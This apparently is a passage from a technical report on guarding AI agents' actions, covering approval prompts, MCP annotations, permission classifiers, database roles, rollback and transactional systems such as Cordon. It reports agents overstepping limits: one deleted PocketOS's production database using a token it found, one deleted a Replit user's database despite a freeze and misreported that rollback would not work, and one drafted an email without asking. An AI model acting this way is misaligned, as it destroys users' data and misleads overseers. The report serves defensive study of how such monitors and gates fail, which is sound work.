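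The runtime should build the description shown to the approver from the stored arguments, because a model deceived by an email will probably describe the payment as the email did. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. The approval should also cover only the arguments shown. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend a new check whenever the arguments change after review.

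### Which calls to pause

Most runtimes let read-only calls run without approval. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or modifies a file, and users can add rules that always allow particular commands.

Products differ widely in how much control they give users over approvals. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked each time an action needed permission and offered no way to grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each tool, but under "Needs approval" it sometimes went ahead without asking. In one case it created an email draft and, when questioned, said it had inferred permission from the request.

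With a tool on somebody else's MCP server, the runtime often has little more than the server's own description to go on. MCP lets servers attach four true-or-false annotations to a tool:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if the server omits it | What a runtime might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Warn before running |
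| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Treat its output as untrusted |

The defaults are set for the worst case, so a tool without annotations should get a confirmation prompt. But according to a Model Context Protocol blog post, many servers omit the annotations, and runtimes vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

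A server can also deliberately mislabel a tool, for example by marking it read-only when it deletes files. The specification therefore requires runtimes to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A runtime can safely use an unknown server's hints to add checks but not to skip them, because a false warning causes only one unnecessary prompt, while a false "read-only" label removes the check that would have caught the deletion.

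Risky calls can run without approval even when annotations are honest. A payment only adds an entry to the bank's records, so a developer could plausibly mark `transfer` as non-destructive, and a runtime that asks for approval only for destructive tools would let it run. A tool's risk also depends on what else the agent can do. Searching a mailbox is fairly safe until the same agent can read a stranger's web page and send messages outside the company. The annotations are fixed in advance, so they cannot reflect this. A Model Context Protocol interest group is discussing whether they should be able to change between calls.

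A runtime could instead have a language model classify each tool by its consequences. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built such a classifier and simulated a user who had banned one kind of action. The classifier let through 14% of the tools the ban should have covered and stopped 4% of the others.

### Asking in the middle of a call

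Sometimes only the receiving service knows that a call needs confirming. A payment server might find, for instance, that the company has never paid this account before. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The agent's client sends the `transfer` call.
2. The server makes no payment. It returns a result of type `input_required`, along with its question.
3. The client puts the question to the user.
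4. The client sends the original call again, with the answer in a field called `inputResponses`.
5. The server checks the answer and makes the payment.

Previously the server had to hold a connection open while it waited for the user's answer. According to the Model Context Protocol, any copy of the server can now handle the second request. That copy may have no record of the first request, so it needs a way to tell which payment the user approved. Otherwise the client could attach approval of a $480 payment to a call for $4,800.

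### What a person knows

The best argument for approval is that the user knows things about the task that nobody wrote into a rule. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task.

The person who makes a request knows which actions it covers, but this is difficult for software to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier behind auto mode, which approves or blocks calls in the user's place. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined (dangerous calls that the classifier approved), the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set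 of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the shared history of the code.

But people also approve things they never asked for. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In this group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 35% allowed the assistant to read private messages. Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, since a user may welcome unrequested help. The 59.6% therefore measures how well approval prompts keep an agent to its task, which is not quite the same as how well they protect the user.

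### What happens to attention

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. These rates alone do not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of calls if one in 1,000 were harmful.

The same announcement describes a more direct test, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers knew that Anthropic was evaluating them but not on what, and they had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on their own projects might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the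 result.

About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because 83% approved the command even when they were fresh. Most testers seem to have treated the prompts as a formality from the start.

Developers' own accounts fit this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that constant prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

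Many users also switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions by June 2026 started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had shown the command but not its effect on the files.

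### The cost of asking

A person who reads the evidence might realistically take 30 seconds to judge each prompt. If a task triggers 40 prompts, approval then takes 20 minutes. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each prompt, and at that pace approval would take about 5 minutes.

Hossain and colleagues measured what the extra time buys. They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and had each person judge 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. The cost of 40 prompts follows from the median times:

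| What the prompt showed | Median time per decision | Time for 40 prompts | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 s | 11 min | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact arguments as well | 23.4 s | 16 min | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 38.6 s | 26 min | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 33.2 s | 22 min | 24.2% | 85.8% |

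These reviewers did far better than Anthropic's testers, even with the short description. One reason is surely that half the requests were bad and reviewing them was the whole job, while a bookkeeper who sees one forged invoice a year has less reason to expect one.

Suppose again that an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful, and that every call triggers an approval prompt. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes 83 hours. Reviewers who performed like Anthropic's testers would catch one or two of the harmful calls, and those who performed like Hossain and colleagues' best group would catch seven or eight. In the best case, the company pays for about 11 hours of review per harmful call stopped. That costs much less than losing $50,000 in a transfer to a thief, but more than restoring a deleted file from a backup.

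### Classifiers in place of prompts

Anthropic's auto mode takes most of these decisions away from the user. In August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans. It allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, and sends almost everything else, including shell commands, to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so neither a persuasive explanation from the agent nor text planted in a tool result can sway it directly.

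The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged. On 10,000 calls by Anthropic employees, this second stage cut the rate of false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. At those rates, the classifier would catch about eight of the 10 harmful calls in the earlier example and stop about 40 good ones, without using any human time on the rest. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decisions back to the user.

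*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results from an independent test on harder material. It gave the agent 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose scope was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project folder, which are never sent to the classifier. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of violations and blocked 31.9% of permitted actions. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work because the benchmark is ambiguous by design, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. But ambiguous requests are the ones where asking the user would help most.

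In August Anthropic also published results from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because the models themselves resisted all but 0.09% of attempts with the permission checks switched off. Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

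Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. For other work, the classifier has reduced interruptions, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

### Better ways to ask

Yan's results suggest that asking people less often is not enough to prevent routine approval. One group of participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, yet this group blocked only 97 of 245 actions that went beyond the task, or 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action individually.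 Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The groups were not fully comparable, though, because Yan assigned all the late recruits to the rules group.

The point at which the runtime asks for approval may matter more than how often it asks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) chose checkpoints by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work after an undetected mistake. Their 48 participants finished tasks 13.54% faster with these checkpoints than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. This method covers mistakes that take time to repair, but a person has to check a wire transfer before the agent makes the call, wherever the other checks fall.

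People seem to engage with plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about how to build something rather than about danger. Still, approving a plan is one decision about a whole task, made when the user is thinking about what they want. The agent, however, writes the plan before it has read everything. A bookkeeper who approves "read this month's invoices and pay them" has not approved account 55120968, which turns up later. Plan approval therefore needs to be followed by a gate that pauses the agent when it departs from the plan or uses a value that was not in it.

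A spending budget limits the loss without requiring anyone to recognize the bad call. Of the 35 participants who set rules in Yan's experiment, 31 chose "ask" for spending, but they could not name an amount. With a $20 limit on unrequested purchases, the assistant could have bought the $12 travel insurance without a prompt but not the $25 airport lounge pass. The forged $480 invoice would also pass under a $1,000 budget. A company that sets a budget is deciding how much it can afford to lose to such mistakes, so the limit should be lower for accounts it has never paid.

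Some companies require two people to approve the riskiest actions. The blogger Changkun describes this as an occasional addition to mandatory approval for irreversible actions and financial transactions. If each reviewer independently approves a bad call with probability *m*, both approve it with probability *m*². This would cut unsafe approvals from 24.2% to 5.9% with the best prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study, but only from 86.4% to 74.6% for Anthropic's testers. A second reviewer also doubles the review time and leads to more good calls being refused. If each reviewer approves 85.8% of legitimate actions, both would approve only 73.6%. Real reviewers are also not independent, because they read the same misleading prompt and each may count on the other to be careful. The second person helps most by checking something different, such as by phoning the supplier while the first compares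 the invoice with the order.

The most promising change is to show what a call will do, which the text of a command may not reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command to delete old build files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, and in one of the paper's two examples it wipes the source code and its history. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in isolation before making its changes real, as Tether does, but a language model decides whether to approve them based on a short report of what changed.

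In a benchmark that hid harm inside ordinary-looking tools, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. A person could read the same report, although Wu and colleagues did not test that.

Hossain and colleagues tested people, and most of the improvement came from simply giving them the evidence. Arranging the same facts around the combined effect lowered unsafe approvals further, from 32.5% to 24.2%, but with 20 people per group the difference could be due to chance. The arrangement made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, and each group approved 7 of 30 such actions. The summary also has to be correct. In a separate test, their monitoring software, which traces where each file came from, detected 89.2%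 of violations, and a reviewer who trusts the summary will probably approve most of the rest.

A sandbox can't show who will end up with the money from a payment. An approval prompt can show the bookkeeper only what the company's own records contain: that the account is new, that the number came from an email, and that the supplier's last twelve payments went to a different account. The simulated user in ROGUE-AI, who stopped every harmful action, always knew what the task had asked for. The bookkeeper still has to phone the supplier to confirm the account, even though they know what the task asked for too.

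## Database writes

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The founder's account, Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), gives this sequence:

1. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.
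2. It ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database stores its files. Railway, the company's cloud provider, hosted the volume.
3. The agent looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single web request with the token attached.
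5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database (the live one that customers use) and the volume's backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. Without the address and token, the request was:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The call's only argument is an identifier, which doesn't show whether the volume holds test data or a company's live records. A gate would have needed a list of production volumes to distinguish the two.

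The next day, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of them. PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday, Railway recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

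It is unclear why the agent chose that volume. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as a confession, but Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, cautions that an account based on the model's own diagnosis is not wholly reliable. Such an explanation is weak evidence of what caused the mistake, because the model writes it afterwards from the record of the conversation.

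### Where the founder and Railway differ

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a developer relations engineer, replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026). He and Crane agree about the request but disagree about the token, the backups and the speed of the recovery.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that a customer can limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project, but he conceded that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. PocketOS's token had the widest scope, the whole account. Both men seem partly right. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the live volume. But the ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in which resources they cover, and none of them permits only changes to domains, which is what Crane thought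 his token did.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the customer's AI had been "granted" a fully permissioned token. According to Crane, the agent found the token. The difference matters little for security, because an agent can use any token in a file it can read.

Crane reported that Railway kept backups on the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. Abdelwahab said Railway also holds off-site "disaster backups" for every customer. The deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Crane agreed. But Crane had contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes of noticing the deletion, and more than 30 hours later he still had no answer on whether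 recovery was possible. His customers spent their Saturday working by hand, although a usable copy of the data existed throughout.

Before the incident, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups as well.

### Replit, July 2025

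In July 2025, before the PocketOS case, Fortune reported that a coding agent from Replit, which sells an online development platform, had deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had put the project under a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

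In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the lost data.

The Replit agent changed data by running commands against the database, while the PocketOS agent removed the disk underneath it. Several standard controls would therefore have helped in only one of the cases:

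| Control | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only role, or row and column permissions | No effect | Would have blocked or limited the deletion |
| Separate environments | Already in place, but the token covered both | Would have kept a development agent away from live data |
| Transaction with rollback | No effect | Would have helped if ordinary code had checked the result before commit |
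| Snapshot or branch | Snapshots on the same volume disappeared with it | A branch would have confined the deletion |
| Delayed deletion | Would have allowed an immediate undo | Would have helped only if it covered rows and tables |
| Separately held backup | Probably what saved the data | A second way to recover if rollback had failed |

### Permissions inside the database

A database has its own user accounts, called roles, and each role has a list of permitted operations. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a rental firm could create this role for an agent that updates bookings:

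```sql
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON reservations TO agent;
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON reservations TO agent;

ALTER TABLE reservations ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY one_office ON reservations TO agent
  USING (office_id = 12);
```

The first two lines alone let the role read reservations but change nothing. The third line lets it change only the `status` column. The last two statements restrict it to the rows of office 12 (other roles then need their own policies). If the agent tries to delete the table's contents, the database rejects the command, and an attempt to cancel every reservation changes only those of office 12.

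These limits are harder to get around than a gate that matches text, because the database applies them to the operation itself, however the agent words the query and whichever program sends it. But they have gaps. A function in PostgreSQL normally runs with its caller's permissions, but its owner can make it run with the owner's instead, which turns the function into a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. The role that owns a table also normally bypasses its row policies, so they do little if a developer connects the agent with the account that created the tables. And a role's permission to cancel bookings covers mistaken cancellations as well as correct ones, so this agent could still cancel every booking at office 12.

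None of these controls would have helped PocketOS, because Railway deleted the disk without going through the database, and the database's list of permissions was deleted with it. The relevant control there is the token's scope, which can be limited by using the narrow credentials described earlier.

### Separate environments

Companies usually keep development, staging and production separate so that a mistake in one does not affect the others. The Replit agent was working in development but could still delete production data, a fault that Masad's change addresses. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but its token worked in both staging and production. Separation protects live data from an agent only if the agent can't reach any production credentials, including old ones in forgotten files.

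Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server. Users log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens expire quickly and are not stored on disk. The server offers a fixed set of tools, but an agent with a shell can still call the API directly if it finds another token, as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection when he says that the fixed tools mean an agent cannot "go rogue". Railway also lets administrators disable certain actions for other members of a workspace, but when Abdelwahab wrote, the two available policies covered public domains and public network proxies, and neither would have prevented a deletion.

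### Transactions and row counts

A transaction gives ordinary software a chance to inspect the result of a write before it becomes permanent. Suppose an agent at the rental firm has to clear out old bookings:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM reservations WHERE pickup_date < '2026-01-01';
-- the database reports 41,250 deleted rows
ROLLBACK;
```

The firm's runtime could commit a write automatically if it affects fewer than 100 rows, and otherwise roll it back and ask a person. This rule is easier to get right than one that interprets the query, because the database has already run the query and counted the rows. Here the agent probably meant 2016, and the row count exposes the mistake.

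This check works only if the runtime controls the commit, so it does not work with the database tools described earlier that commit each query immediately. An agent that can send its own COMMIT can bypass the check. A transaction also should not stay open for hours while a manager decides, because anyone else who needs to change the same rows has to wait. According to *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), long transactions also force the database to keep old versions of its data and delay its cleanup.

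### Snapshots and branches

A snapshot is a saved copy of a database at one moment. A branch is a copy that an agent can also change. It shares all unchanged data with the original, so it takes up little space at first.

Ang and colleagues describe an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a shop's customer records. It creates a branch, B1, and adds a column for the tier. It then creates B2 from B1 and fills the column using each customer's payments. Tests show almost everyone in the lowest tier, so the agent returns to B1, creates B3 from it and tries new thresholds. The new thresholds pass, and the agent merges B3 into the main database and deletes the other branches, so the bad thresholds never reach live data.

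*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) proposed redesigning databases for agents that try out alternatives before one is chosen. In one of its examples, an agent finding a new crew for a delayed flight tries several options, each with dozens of updates, and presents them to a human, who decides.

Current products support this only in part. Ang and colleagues tested six setups on five kinds of agent work, with a limit of two hours for each, and none completed all five. The two most complete systems were Neon and Dolt. Neon runs queries on a branch with almost no slowdown, but takes 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but its reads become 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulate.

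Much of the difficulty comes from scale. One workload has 1,000 workers running simulations in parallel, each on its own branch. A company that wants an agent to test one change to its tables needs only a few branches. Dolt completed the software development workload, in which five workers took 20 steps each.

A harder problem for a business is that other people use the database while the agent works, which Ang and colleagues assume doesn't happen. At a rental firm where clerks take bookings all day, replacing the main database with the agent's branch, or restoring a snapshot, would erase the bookings made in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this kind of loss in SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. Dropping a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also destroyed a row that someone else had since added. A safer undo compares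 the agent's changes with the current data and stops if anyone has changed the same rows. In a similar test on text files, a merge of this kind kept later edits to separate paragraphs and left overlapping ones for a person to resolve.

A runtime can also save only the rows a write is about to change. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, the write then counts as restorable, but only if the save succeeded before the call ran. A saved copy never lowers the risk rating of a call that sends information out.

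### Delayed deletion and separate backups

With delayed deletion, a delete command marks the data for removal and hides it, and the software erases it later. PocketOS noticed its loss quickly and could have undone the deletion long before Railway's 48-hour window closed. But if an agent deletes a volume that the company uses once a quarter, the window will probably close before anyone notices.

Railway's delay covers deleted volumes and projects, but it would not bring back a table that an agent dropped inside a running database. Developers can build the same delay into their tables by adding a column that marks a row as deleted and having a separate program erase marked rows after a month. An agent whose role can set the mark but not delete rows then cannot remove a record immediately.

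Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions when the agent deleted the PocketOS volume, but the agent used an older route that lacked the delay. Abdelwahab's remedy is to apply the same undo to every route. He also describes staged changes, which let a user review a batch of changes to a project and discard any of them before they take effect. Staging in this sense means preparing a change without committing it, rather than testing it in a staging environment.

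A backup protects against an agent only if whatever deletes the original cannot also delete the backup. Regional replication, which keeps a live copy in another location, is not enough because the deletion reaches the copy too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that Google Cloud wiped a $124 billion fund's systems despite regional replication, and that the fund kept its data only because it also had a backup with another company. The same article notes that on 20 May 2026 Google blocked Railway's account, taking Railway offline. A customer with both its database and its backups at Railway would presumably have lost access to both.

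A company's agents should not be able to reach the credentials for its backups, and the backups have to be recent. PocketOS got its customers running again from a three-month-old backup, but it lacked every booking and signup made since then.

### Why a rollback cannot recall an email

A transaction can undo a change because the database keeps the old values and hides the new ones from other users until commit. It has no such control over anything outside itself. Suppose the rental firm's agent misreads a note and cancels reservation 8812:

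1. The runtime opens a transaction, and the agent sets the reservation's status to "cancelled".
2. The firm's software calls an email service, which tells the customer.
3. A later step fails, and the runtime rolls the transaction back.

After the rollback, the database again shows the booking as confirmed, but the customer has an email that contradicts it and may already have rented a car elsewhere. Likewise, if step 2 is a refund, the money has left the firm, and the rollback removes only the firm's record of having sent it.

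Two services can commit together only if both support a protocol for doing so, and as Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, point out, email servers and ordinary web APIs don't. Developers therefore use a pattern called the transactional outbox. The software writes the email into a table instead of sending it:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE reservations SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 8812;
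INSERT INTO outbox (reservation, message)
  VALUES (8812, 'Your reservation is cancelled.');
COMMIT;
```

A separate program reads the `outbox` table and sends the messages in it. It can read the new row only after commit, so if the runtime rolls back, the database discards both the message and the cancellation. Once the program has sent the email, the database can't undo it.

When steps commit separately, the usual method is the saga, which dates from 1987. Each step has a compensating action, such as a refund for a charge, and the software runs these actions in reverse order when a later step fails. Some consequences remain even after compensation succeeds, which *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls "phantom compensation". If the agent reinstates reservation 8812, the customer still has the new booking with a rival, which the firm's tools did not create and cannot cancel.

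PocketOS ran into the same problem at a larger scale. After it restored the old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but Stripe, its payment processor, was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out.

Systems that automate compensation also need a rule for tools that have no known undo. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs each call and later runs the paired undo action. If it finds no pair, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This default is convenient for tools that only read, but it would also treat an email tool, which has no undo, as harmless, and mistakes with such tools do the most harm. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat any unrecognized tool as irreversible. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable,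 and requires explicit permission for the non-compensable ones.

### Cordon

Chen and colleagues built Cordon, which they published in June 2026, to apply the idea of a transaction to an agent's whole task. Cordon sits where the runtime dispatches tool calls and works in three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works as usual, but Cordon applies its file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent can read back and nobody else can see. Outside effects, such as messages, go into a queue. Cordon also records which results each change or message came from.
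2. **Validate.** Cordon checks all the changes and queued effects together against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the check passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the queued effects. Otherwise it discards the copy and cancels the queue.

The condition for committing a task *T* is

commit(*T*) ⟹ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*),

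where *C* stands for the current intent, authority and policy, *E* for the outside effects, and *W* and *D* for the agent's writes and deletions. In words, a task may commit only if it passes the check, its outside effects are all still in the queue, and Cordon can still undo its changes.

In the earlier example of the Slack message that might contain a secret key, Cordon can trace the message back through the summary to the log. If the log contains a secret and the policy does not allow the channel to receive it, the message stays in the queue.

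Chen and colleagues made the 45 risky workflows by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk: sensitive writes, sensitive writes hidden inside commands, messages containing secrets, commands that upload data derived from secrets, and mass deletions. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Checks modelled on the existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after commit, while Cordon stopped all 45.

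In one workflow, an agent investigating a checkout fault ran a routine-looking helper command that also added data to a configuration file for remote logins. This change was not visible in the tool call but appeared in the shadow copy. In another workflow, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files at once than the policy allowed.

The comparison is biased in Cordon's favour because it used reconstructions of the rival defences, based on where each product checks, rather than the products themselves, and because the same team wrote the workflows, the policy and Cordon. A perfect score on such a test shows that Cordon can enforce rules its developers anticipated, but is little evidence that it can enforce others.

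Rollback is easier to measure. In 15 trials, a scripted agent made a bad change, the system rolled it back, and a check confirmed whether the task could continue. Chen and colleagues compared Cordon with three ways of using Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code:

| Method | Median rollback time | Median time for the whole recovery test | Median differences left in the files | Task could continue |
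|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Cordon's rollback is fast because it only discards a separate copy. Making that copy beforehand takes time, so the whole test took longer than with Git. Neither delay matters much next to the seconds a model takes to reply. Git restore and reset left new, untracked files behind, and even the most thorough Git method failed when the agent had changed file permissions.

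On the risky workflows, tasks took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when a person approved each risky action. When Cordon rejected those actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds, partly because harmful runs ended early. Cordon would not save time this way on ordinary tasks. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents completed about as many with Cordon as without it, 90.0% against 87.5% on one set and 100% in both cases on the other.

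### What Cordon leaves open

Cordon's guarantees cover only actions that pass through it and have effects it can observe. It either rejects plugins that cannot describe their effects or records them as boundary violations.

Cordon's shadow copy consists of files, so a write to a database on another company's servers would presumably have to wait in the queue as an outside effect. The agent could not then read its own change before commit. Agents often need to do so in database work, as when they add a column and then fill it. To handle such tasks, Cordon would need a branch or an open transaction in the database itself.

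In the PocketOS case, Cordon would probably have stopped the request, because it blocks network access from shell commands by default. If the developers had allowed Railway's address for deployments, Cordon would have held the request only if they had also declared such requests as outside effects.

If a crash interrupts a command partway through, Cordon flags the task for manual review. If the crash comes during commit, Cordon finishes the job from a list of planned changes, provided the files still match that list. It does not resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed (see the discussion of duplicate writes under reliability costs).

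Holding every outside effect until the end also requires that the agent can finish without a response. If the agent has to email a customer to ask for a new pickup time, that email must leave the queue before the task ends. The task then has to commit in parts, and Cordon cannot roll back the email if a later part fails.

### Other systems for undoing an agent's work

Atomix, a system from Mohammadi and colleagues, sorts effects by whether they can be undone. Database writes run immediately, and if the task fails, Atomix runs a compensating action for each. It holds emails and transfers until the whole task commits and notifies the agent that the message is waiting. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then writes a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

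Atomix also makes a task wait until earlier work on the same record has finished. In a test where agents tried to cancel an order and change its address at the same time, this prevented conflicting writes. Without it, about five conflicting writes per run went through.

Mohammadi and colleagues then tried to make each system send emails from tasks that were later going to fail:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
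|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

Atomix sent no invalid emails, but this result depends on a developer labelling each tool correctly. A wrong label let 60% of the invalid emails through. Two older techniques also sent none once set up for email. Atomix's advantage was that it needed 17 lines of code per tool instead of 30 or 50.

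When 30% of tool calls failed at random, Atomix completed 17 of 30 retail tasks without leaving errors behind. Restarting from checkpoints did about as well, completing 16, while the other methods completed at most 7% of the tasks.

Before a tool call runs, *POLAR* (2026) looks for a sequence of tools that would reverse the proposed action, and rejects the call if reversal seems too unlikely. But it checks that sequence against the current state without fully simulating the state after the action, so it can approve a reversal plan that would fail when needed.

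The approaches differ most in what other people can see before commit:

| System | Database and file changes before commit | Emails and payments before commit | If the task fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | Files change in a hidden copy | Held in a queue | Discards the copy and the queue | Hosted databases have no hidden copy |
| Atomix | Made at once | Held in a queue | Runs an undo action for each change | Others may act on a change before its undo |
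| Robust Agent Compensation | Made at once | Sent at once | Runs an undo action where it finds one | Treats tools without an undo as harmless |
| Branching databases | Made on a branch | Not covered | Deletes the branch | Merging with other people's changes |

Suppose the rental firm's agent cancels a booking through Atomix and the task fails a minute later. Atomix restores the booking, but in that minute a clerk may have given the car to someone else. If the agent had worked on a branch, the clerk would have seen the original booking throughout. A branch does not hold back emails, so the firm would still need an outbox that releases them only after the merge. Most systems still leave the database as it is, and many of them cannot undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works provide any form of rollback, and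 fewer still can reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

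## Funds transfers

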